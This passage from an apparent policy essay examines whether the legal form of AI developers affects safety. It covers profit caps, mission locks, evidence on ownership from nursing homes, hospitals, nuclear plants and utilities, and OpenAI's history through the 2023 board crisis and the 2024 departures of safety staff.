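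The cap makes the gamble unattractive, as its designers hoped, but it also leaves the investor with nothing to gain from the delay. If the delay carries a 10% risk that a rival takes the whole market, waiting is worth 270 to an uncapped investor but only 90 to a capped one, who would rather sell at once.

In a similar example from Weiss, an investor owns half of a company worth $100 million and can veto a safety feature, which is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or reduce it to $90 million. If his returns are capped at $500 million, he gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature, as an uncapped investor would. With a cap of $50 million, he loses $2.5 million on average, so he opposes it unless he cares enough about the public. With a cap of $5 million, he receives the same amount either way, so even a slight concern for the public is enough for him to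 support it. A cap therefore seems to work best when it is far below what the investor could otherwise expect, but few investors would accept such a cap.

Much of this depends on who holds the veto. OpenAI's investors had no formal vote on safety. The non-profit controlled the company and would have received the extra 200 from the delay in the table, so it had a financial reason to wait. The investors' reluctance to wait would matter only if they had informal control. Weiss notes that investors' reported pressure to remove OpenAI's caps suggests the caps did affect them, though some critics had dismissed the caps as too high to affect anyone.

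He is more persuasive about money that investors make outside the cap. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups worldwide. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% ranked financial returns above strategic aims, such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. Microsoft, for example, obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, and a cap on its share of OpenAI's profits did not limit its earnings from the licence.

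Executives can also have financial interests outside the company. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman held a stake, including the fusion company Helion. Even if the terms are fair, such deals give an executive a reason to want growth, and a cap on returns from OpenAI shares would not weaken that reason.

### What ordinary company law already allows

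OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual legal forms partly to protect directors who put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. Weiss considers this protection largely unnecessary. Like McDonnell and Rozenshtein, he argues that courts defer to directors' business judgment, and that shareholders can rarely overcome this deference without proving that a decision was made in bad faith or was utterly irrational. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, though such a promise does not cover a deliberate breach of duty. Venture capitalists very rarely sue founders, because other founders would then avoid them.

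Ordinary company law is less protective when a company is about to be sold for cash, because directors generally have to put shareholders' returns first. They can no longer argue that a more careful buyer who pays less will benefit shareholders in the long run. Weiss acknowledges this rule but does not explore what it would mean for a frontier developer, whose most important safety decision might be the choice of buyer. A PBC's duty to balance interests could make a real difference in such a sale.

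The *Not for Private Gain* letters are more concerned with directors who neglect safety. Existing law allows a board to put safety first, and the signatories wanted law that would make it do so. According to Weiss, the safeguards they wanted to keep included:

- the non-profit's full control over management, including the power to fire the company's directors and executives;
- a board with a majority of independent directors;
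- supervision by attorneys general, who oversee charities but not PBCs;
- the caps on investors' profits.

Legal scholars called a public benefit corporation's duty to its public purpose "toothless in practice". There had been no reported Delaware lawsuit to enforce that duty. By default, even a controlling shareholder can only replace the directors, not make decisions for them.

Weiss accepts this description but thinks contracts can fill the gap. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to contract with shareholders not to take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. An ordinary company could use such a contract to give a safety body a veto over releases. Courts have not yet tested this use of the law, and profit-minded shareholders might challenge it.

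Contracts are also a weak replacement for charity law because the parties can usually agree to change them, and a purely private agreement gives an attorney general no legal basis to intervene.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar problem, because it exists for a purpose and has no human beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company can sue the trustees, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes, shareholders may sue trustees who cost them money but are unlikely to sue those who approve a dangerous and profitable plan. Fan and Nguyen add that a court would struggle to measure progress towards "benefiting humanity", or a harm that has not happened yet.

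Staff can also appeal to a stated mission, which an ordinary company might not have, but such appeals do not always favour caution. In their letter demanding Altman's return, nearly all of OpenAI's staff accused the board of undermining the mission.

### The cost in capital and talent

Weiss finally objects that locks make it harder to raise money and hire people. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes, so a profit cap removes the returns they need most. They also want a say in when and to whom the startup is sold, and may pay less for their shares if an outside overseer controls that decision. Founders may put in less effort if overseers can replace them on debatable safety grounds, and employees may prefer uncapped shares elsewhere. Even the mild PBC form is rare. One study he cites counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between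 2013 and 2019, when venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments in total.

OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore these conventions because investors badly wanted to back them. Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million when the median for such rounds was $11 million, and its second raised $580 million against a median of $23 million. Weiss concludes that mission locks are unsuitable for the typical AI startup, which is a good reason not to require them everywhere. But the few startups that train frontier models are more likely to have the bargaining power that a lock requires.

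A developer's bargaining power with investors may not last. As OpenAI's need for capital grew, its investors pressed harder for changes to its structure. A mission lock could therefore be strongest when a developer is small and its models are fairly harmless, and weakest when the models have become dangerous and expensive. For frontier developers, this seems a more serious problem than the difficulties a typical startup faces.

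Weiss also counts slower innovation as a loss to society. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count some of that slowdown as a gain, as long as less careful developers do not take the lead. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns that they might, because employees and investors who doubt the dangers can move to companies with fewer restrictions. It concludes that a public worried about serious threats from AI should not leave the matter to private arrangements.

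### Mandatory committees and public retreats

Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This would stop investors from favouring startups without such a committee, at least among companies under the same law. It would not give the committee its own computers or money, so its members would face the same informal pressure as any other overseers.

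Weiss wants regulators to look beyond legal structure and ask whom a developer cannot do without. This is sensible advice, but outsiders may find it hard to follow because a supplier's private threat may leave no public trace, unlike votes and board seats, which appear in legal documents.

Defenders can also reply that formal rules are visible. A developer that never promised to put safety first can cut its safety work without telling anyone. OpenAI had to explain publicly why it wanted to end its non-profit's control, and it revised the plan in May 2025 after weeks of criticism. But even a formal safeguard can become hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2025, after the restructuring, the *Not for Private Gain* campaign complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its current profit caps.

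## Evidence from hospitals, nursing homes, utilities and laboratories

Nursing homes, hospitals, power plants and water utilities have different kinds of owners, and their failures are common enough to measure. Researchers have used these sectors to test whether ownership affects quality that customers cannot easily judge.

### Non-profit and for-profit nursing homes

More than two-thirds of American nursing homes are for-profit, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021). Many residents are too ill to compare homes or leave a bad one, so nursing homes are a good place to look for contract failure.

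*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant comparison favoured non-profit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three, while the rest had less consistent results. In pooled results for the four most common measures, non-profit homes did significantly better on two, staffing and pressure ulcers. They also had 7% lower odds of physically restraining residents and about 10% fewer faults in government inspections, but neither difference was statistically significant.

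Most of this evidence compares different homes, which makes it vulnerable to selection effects. A charity in a rich suburb may have healthier residents and find it easier to hire nurses, and a company that bought the same building would have both advantages too. *Observational evidence of for profit delivery and inferior nursing home care* cites three systematic reviews that found poorer care in for-profit homes. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because reviews of similar studies will share the same biases.

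### Following a home through a sale

A stronger design follows homes before and after a sale and compares them with homes that weren't sold. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose deaths rise from 16 to 19 per hundred patients at homes that are sold, and from 15 to 16 at homes that aren't. The estimated effect of a sale is the difference between the two rises, or 2 extra deaths per hundred patients.

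This removes any permanent difference between the two groups, such as location, and any change that affects both equally, such as a bad flu season. It would also have correctly shown no effect for the twenty hypothetical developers described earlier, because their founders hold back the same share of risky releases with or without a mission lock. The design can still mislead if something else changes when the owner does.

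Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used this approach to study private-equity firms, which buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private-equity firms bought 1,674. The researchers tracked deaths among 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, during short stays and the 90 days afterwards.

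After they were bought, nursing homes admitted fewer people with dementia or depression and fewer who needed help with daily tasks. Healthier patients are less likely to die, so a simple before-and-after comparison of death rates would understate the harm.

Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using the distance from patients' homes to nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and about a third choose the closest. The researchers ranked patients by how much closer they lived to a private-equity home than to any other for-profit home. In the nearer half, 24% went to a private-equity home, compared with 4% in the farther half, but the two halves were very similar in age, sex, marital status and impairments. If distance affects survival only by changing which home a patient enters, the homes must have caused any extra deaths in the nearer half. In simplified terms, if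 the death rate were 0.4 percentage points higher in that half because an extra 20% of patients went to private-equity homes, the death rate among those extra patients would have risen by 2 points.

Gupta and colleagues found that the death rate rose by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average. Without the distance method, the increase was 0.3 points, or about 2%. They kept the 11% figure in the version that a finance journal published in 2024. They estimate that private-equity ownership caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. That total depends heavily on the distance method, since the simpler estimate would imply only about 3,400.

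Several other findings make the larger estimate more believable. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the most medical work, and deaths rose less among the sickest patients (about 8%) than among healthier ones (about 14%). The researchers also repeated the analysis with false, earlier purchase dates and found little or no effect before the true date. Chain size does not explain the result, because it also held for large chains that stayed about the same size.

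But Gupta and colleagues compared only for-profit homes, so they cannot say whether a non-profit would have done better. Investor-owned AI developers could likewise differ a great deal from one another, depending on how much debt they carry and how soon their owners want to sell.

HCR Manorcare, a large chain, is an example. The Carlyle Group bought it in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later, Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to start paying rent. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care then deteriorated, and the chain entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

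Other evidence is more favorable to private equity. Huang and Bowblis, whom Gupta and colleagues cite, used a similar distance method on five chains in Ohio and found little sign of worse care, although they did not look at deaths. Other researchers found that private-equity purchases improved nurse staffing where nursing homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not. In other industries, private-equity purchases have improved product quality and workplace safety. Gupta and colleagues suggest that results differ there because customers can judge what they buy and government subsidies matter less.

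### Hospitals

The evidence from hospitals supports the idea that non-profits are safer much less strongly. *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 31 American studies of patient outcomes, such as deaths and surgical complications. Most found no statistically significant difference between non-profit and for-profit hospitals, but studies of heart conditions found worse outcomes at for-profit hospitals on average.

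Most studies with national data found higher short-term death rates at government hospitals than at non-profits. However, studies that analysed individual patients, instead of averages for whole hospitals, found no significant difference between any of the three types. Government hospitals also gave more free care than non-profits, so their patients may be poorer or sicker in ways that the data don't capture.

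Method also affected the comparison between non-profit and for-profit hospitals. Researchers without data on patients' other illnesses tended to find that for-profit hospitals were worse, while those who adjusted for them found no significant difference. Eggleston and colleagues warn against treating the adjusted studies as a gold standard, because they tended to have other weaknesses, such as older data.

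Even where ownership was related to outcomes, the relationship was weak. Most correlations were below 0.1, which means that ownership explained less than 1% of the variation left after other factors. Hospitals of the same type seemed to differ from one another at least as much as the types differed. In their 2008 version, Eggleston and colleagues put slightly more weight on ownership. They thought it was related to quality in several contexts, but found that the pooled results depended on which studies they included.

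The large number of studies can make this literature look stronger than it is, because many researchers analysed the same hospitals in overlapping years. The United States has fewer than 6,000 hospitals, but an earlier review that favoured non-profits described its studies as covering more than 26,000, so it must have counted many hospitals several times.

Eggleston and colleagues also reviewed 15 studies of unprofitable care, such as treating people who can't pay. This is perhaps the closest hospital equivalent to AI safety work that protects strangers, because the hospital bears the cost and its paying customers gain little. Most researchers found that for-profit hospitals provided less of it than non-profits, or about the same amount. The gap was largest in studies that did not model competition between hospitals, and essentially disappeared in studies that did, or that followed hospitals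 over several years to allow for differences between local markets. For-profit hospitals in Florida gave significantly less unprofitable care than non-profits, while those in California gave at least as much.

If non-profits were better only because caring people chose to run them, studies of hospitals that changed type should have found smaller differences than other studies did. Eggleston and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two groups of studies. This is mild evidence against a large selection effect, but most of the differences were too small for the comparison to be very informative.

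### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Around 2000, many American states let electricity producers compete on price, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors, before and after the sales, with those that utilities had kept, and found that safety had improved at the sold reactors.

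Her measures included unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All of these fell at the reactors that were sold, relative to those that stayed with utilities. The sold plants also produced more electricity after the sales, so the improvement in safety does not seem to have come from running the reactors less.

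Hausman thinks the profit motive itself explains the improvement. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, and an independent owner loses a lot of money each day it stands idle. Fires and malfunctions can lead to long shutdowns, so the owner has good reason to prevent them. The old utilities had less to lose because regulators set their prices to cover their costs.

The result may be weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, one of the main safety measures. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in the same journal. If Lei and Tsai are right, there is no good evidence that the sales made shutdowns rarer. But unsafe events are so few that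 a moderate change in either direction could go undetected.

The plants in the comparison belonged to investors both before and after they were sold. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities. The sales changed how owners earned money, so the comparison doesn't show whether a private company runs a reactor more safely than a state or a charity would.

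### Public and private facilities under the same rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared publicly and privately owned facilities. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

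Public facilities broke the rules more often. The percentages in the last column follow from the coefficients in their statistical models:

| Violation | How common overall | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 11% of facilities in a year | 15% higher odds |
| Serious, often persistent breach of clean-air rules | 5% of facilities in a year | 28% higher odds |
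| Contaminated or improperly treated drinking water | 0.15 per utility per year | 62% more violations |
| Missed water tests, late reports or failure to inform the public | 0.69 per utility per year | 73% more violations |

For air pollution, the higher odds mean that only about one more facility in a hundred breaks the rules each year. The gap for water is larger. Missed water tests are also the nearest equivalent to an AI developer skipping an evaluation it was supposed to run. They depend more on management than contamination levels do, since some utilities start with dirtier water.

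Public facilities that broke environmental rules were less likely than private ones to face penalties, according to Konisky in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A private utility can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. A fine on a public agency also punishes the taxpayers whom the regulator is meant to serve, and a regulator can't realistically close a town's only water supplier. Public agencies may also have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several legal and administrative battles over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

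This study's main weakness is that it does not follow facilities through a change of owner. Konisky and Teodoro adjust for past violations, local poverty and other factors, but public owners may still have ended up with the hardest facilities to run. Wallsten and Kosec had earlier concluded from drinking-water data that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro argue that those results do show differences by ownership and, allowing for differences in method, broadly agree with their own.

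Regulators' records could also be biased. A federal audit found that states underreported water violations. If officials were especially lenient in recording violations by public utilities, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

### When unsafe conduct costs the owner money

The two studies with the strongest designs examined nursing homes bought by private-equity firms and nuclear plants that changed owners. In both, the new owners had stronger reasons to pursue profit. More patients died in the nursing homes, but the nuclear plants became safer or stayed about as safe as before.

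The most likely explanation is that reactor owners lose money when safety is poor, while nursing homes often don't. When a regulator shuts a reactor, its owner stops earning money from it. Nursing homes get about three-quarters of their revenue from the government, mostly at fixed daily rates that do not depend on quality. Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans, pays about $209 a day, and Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that an additional day of care costs about $160. The home therefore earns roughly $49 a day whether the care is good or bad. Patients also respond little to published quality ratings, so a home with a poor rating loses few customers.

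This pattern fits the economic theory described earlier. It also helps explain the results for public facilities, which face weaker penalties and break the rules more often.

The evidence for non-profits is weaker. It comes mainly from nursing homes, where selection effects are most likely to distort the comparisons, and the advantage largely disappears in hospitals. The non-profit form may still have some effect, but these findings give little reason to expect a large one. For a particular AI developer, it may be more useful to ask what its owners would lose after a serious failure than whether it is a charity.

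### How far the evidence carries to AI

Nursing homes and reactors differ from AI developers in several ways that matter for these findings.

How often a harm occurs affects how well a study can measure it. About one in six of the nursing-home patients died during their stay or within 90 days, so Gupta and colleagues could detect a change of a few percent. Even minor events at nuclear plants were rare enough to make the estimates noisy, and Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe at all. She had to assume that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of disaster.

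Data on AI disasters would be even scarcer. If each of twelve developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of no catastrophe over ten years would be about 89%. If a bad legal form doubled the risk for all twelve, the chance of no catastrophe would still be about 79%. An observer would most likely see no catastrophe in either case and learn almost nothing about legal form. Smaller failures are easier to count, but they may have different causes from the largest ones.

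Severe harm also weakens the incentive that seems to have worked at nuclear plants. Hausman points out that owners have limited liability, so they do not pay the full cost of a disaster. If a developer is worth $100 billion and its model causes $1 trillion of damage, the shareholders lose at most $100 billion and other people bear the remaining $900 billion.

Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and she warns that the result might not hold without one. AI regulation is much newer, and regulators agree less about what a safe system looks like or how to test for it. For now, investor-owned AI developers may therefore be more like the nursing homes than the reactors. This could change if governments gained the power to halt a developer's operations and used it. State-owned developers might respond less to that power if regulators are as reluctant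 to punish them as they are to punish public utilities.

A developer's finances may also matter. Hausman suspects that a plant nearing permanent closure might skip repairs because its owner has few future profits to protect. A developer running out of money could skip safety tests for the same reason, whatever its legal form.

The nursing-home evidence suggests that competition can sometimes improve staffing, but this finding is harder to apply to AI. Half of the nursing-home patients stayed within five miles of where they lived, and a home that spent more on nurses had no reason to fear losing the whole market to a careless rival abroad. AI developers compete around the world and may believe that the leader will gain a lasting advantage. In the race model described earlier, a developer can lose the lead by being cautious.

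The hospital results may be the most relevant here. Non-profit and for-profit hospitals differed less in data from the 1990s than in data from the 1980s. Eggleston and colleagues note that some theories predict this when competition increases. Better research methods explain part of the change. But if competition did push non-profit hospitals to behave more like companies, a charity in a global AI race would probably face stronger pressure of the same kind.

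### Laboratories and foundation-owned companies

Laboratories are a closer match for AI research, since their staff also work with hazards they do not fully understand, but none of the studies described here covers them. A sound comparison between universities and companies would need both to report the same kinds of accident, and would have to count accidents per hour of hazardous work. It would also have to account for experience, because a university trains many beginners, while a company may employ people who have carried out the same procedure for years.

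Companies controlled by a foundation, such as Carlsberg, are the closest match for OpenAI's structure and could help show whether a charity keeps control once a business is large and profitable. But counting only the foundation-controlled companies that exist today would exaggerate how long such control lasts, because the sample would leave out foundations that sold their companies or lost control of them. A fair test would start with every foundation-controlled company in some past year and count how many a foundation still controlled decades later. It would also need to measure what the foundations did with their control, since a foundation can keep control without ever using it to make products safer.

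## OpenAI from its founding to the board crisis, 2015 to 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no owners. From 2019 the charity controlled a company with investors. In November 2023 the charity's board used that control to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, but agreed to take him back five days later.

Much of the public record of these years comes from co-founder Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and nearly everyone involved had something to gain. OpenAI chose which emails to publish. By the time of the trial, Musk, former technology chief Mira Murati and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had each founded another AI company. Shivon Zilis, a former director, worked for Musk's company Neuralink and was the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The emails from 2015 to 2018 are probably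 the best evidence, because their writers were not yet preparing for court. The verdict adds little evidence, since the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, as SFist reports.

### A charity with no owners

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) gave two reasons for having no owners: researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on helping people, and a leading institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests once human-level AI came within reach.

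Three weeks earlier, Altman had suggested a more specific safeguard in an email to Musk that OpenAI (2024) later published. The bylaws would require board consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit was probably better.

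The announcement originally said that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both quoted it that way. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely". It is unclear when or why OpenAI removed the word, and a small edit to an old web page is weak evidence about conduct.

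The founders also announced that donors had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, the first chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk urged them to name a much bigger figure to "avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. By March 2024 the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, about a seventh of the amount pledged. Press reports from the trial put Musk's contribution at $38 million.

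### The dispute over a for-profit arm

In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run the processors for a year. Donors could have paid for that, but he expected spending to grow exponentially. He thought the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, might cost almost $10 billion, more than seventy times what the donors eventually gave.

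Nine days later, Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit in 2018, and become a government project at an unspecified date. He was treating legal form as a stage in a plan rather than a permanent commitment.

Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit, but he wanted to be its chief executive and to own more than half of it. He proposed to appoint four directors and give the other founders three seats. He said his control would shrink to about a quarter of the votes as the board grew to sixteen. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the for-profit in September 2017.

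On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that this structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the negotiations and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough. They were unusually worried about who would control AI, but the expectation of shares they did not yet own had been enough to distract them.

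Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He withheld money during the negotiations, and Reid Hoffman, another donor and a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. So even a pure charity was exposed to informal control by a donor who owned no part of it.

The parties still disagree about motives. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman also testified that he doubted Musk would give up control voluntarily, because leaders of successful startups rarely do. *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (The Citizen, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that the others had wanted a for-profit in which they owned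 as much as possible. Brockman's private journal gives this some support. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman asked himself that question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. The entry shows that he was thinking about money, but not that money was the reason for any decision.

In January 2018, Musk said OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google without dramatic action, and he favoured attaching it to Tesla. Brockman answered that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground and that it should try its best to remain a non-profit. But he also reported that the people he had spoken to were interested in donating and had a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk left the board the following month.

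### The promise to stop competing

In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, declaring that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Typically, this would apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

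In the race model described earlier, this promise amounts to having no enmity towards a careful leader. A leader that believed the promise would have one fewer rival to fear, and so less reason to skip precautions. But OpenAI gave it several reasons for doubt. OpenAI would judge for itself which rivals shared its values, whether they were careful enough, and how close they were to success, and it would work out the terms case by case. A developer that thinks itself the most responsible in the field may never decide that a rival qualifies.

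OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over the technology's effects, and that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This gave it a reason to race other developers. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had not invoked the Charter's promise to assist a rival. Its 2026 statement of principles omits the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

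### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company called OpenAI LP to raise money and give employees a share in its success. OpenAI (2019) described an arrangement that worked as follows:

1. The original charity stayed in control. Its board governed the new company, which took over most of the staff, then around 100 people.
2. Investors and employees became limited partners, which gave them a claim on profits but no control.
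3. Each partner agreed a profit cap in advance. At the first investors' cap of 100 times, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the charity would get the rest.
4. Every partner signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake. The paperwork opened with a large purple box that warned them of this.
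5. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake, and only directors without one could vote where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said that licences to any AGI would benefit the charity and humanity rather than investors.

These terms were unusually strong on paper, but the voting rule depended on somebody noticing a conflict. A payout to investors is an obvious conflict, but a product launch can serve both the mission and the investors, and managers may not think to ask the board about it. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without communicating with the directors at all. ChatGPT was closely related to models that OpenAI already offered to developers, so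 the release may not have been especially dangerous. But directors cannot withhold consent to a launch they don't know about, so launching without telling them would have defeated the safeguard Altman suggested in 2015.

The terms also did not address suppliers. In December 2018, before the company existed, Altman was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Microsoft then invested $1 billion, according to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, and another $10 billion in 2023. The second investment was about 74 times the total donations.

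### The five days in November 2023

The board had eight members when the company began, five of whom did not work at OpenAI. By November 2023 it had six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. The outsiders were not a majority, so Sutskever's vote was decisive.

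| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 17 November | Sutskever and the three outsiders remove Altman from his job and the board, and Brockman from the chair. Murati becomes interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| 18–19 November | Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return. The board instead replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. |
| 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. Staff threaten to follow them. Sutskever says he regrets his part in the firing. |
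| 21–22 November | The board agrees to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board, and D'Angelo stays with two new directors. |

The board had the legal power to do all this. Any company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and a charity's directors have no shareholders who could vote them out or sue them in response.

More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter demanding that the board resign. They said they might move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. They had a lot of money at stake, because outside investors were pulling out of a plan to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's shares at zero.

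According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of the documents, although many people found it absurd. The directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose. In the Charter, OpenAI had said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve a good outcome, and it had described circumstances in which it would stop competing.

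After Sutskever changed sides, the outsiders still held three of the four remaining seats, so they could have kept Altman out. But because of Microsoft's offer, most of OpenAI's researchers would probably then have continued their work at a company with no Charter, no profit cap and no charity in control. The move might have slowed them for a while, though Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have shortened the delay. A director who cared only about the mission therefore had a reason to give in.

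### Disputed reasons and the outside review

When the board fired Altman, it said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said Altman had tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. That month, she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, because self-governance would not reliably withstand profit incentives.

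Some of the trial testimony supports the complaint about candour. Sutskever said he had spent months gathering evidence before the firing. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a former director who had voted to remove Altman described a pattern of deception. Murati testified that Altman had once told her, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If her account is right, it is the most direct evidence that his lack of candour affected safety.

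Altman has never accepted this account. In March 2024 he said he had believed that a former director was harming OpenAI, but that he should have handled the disagreement with more grace. When Musk's lawyer asked him on the witness stand about accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

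The review's client was the new board, which had replaced most of the old one, so its conclusions deserve some caution, although D'Angelo had voted for the firing and still sat on the new board. The review also separates trust from safety too sharply. Directors who meet a few times a year learn about safety mostly from the chief executive. If OpenAI's directors could not rely on what Altman told them, they could not oversee safety properly, even if no particular product alarmed them.

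### Departures and the promised computing capacity

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing capacity. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of computing capacity and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

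The promise covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the team would still get 20 units, or 2% of the total. The wording also left unclear whether the team would get a fifth of the machines throughout the four years or a fixed amount of computing spread over them. Failing to provide even the smaller amount would be a serious breach, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI provided it, because the company has not published how it divided its capacity.

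Several other people who worked on safety left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned in April and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August, as Leike had done in May. Miles Brundage, who advised on the company's readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

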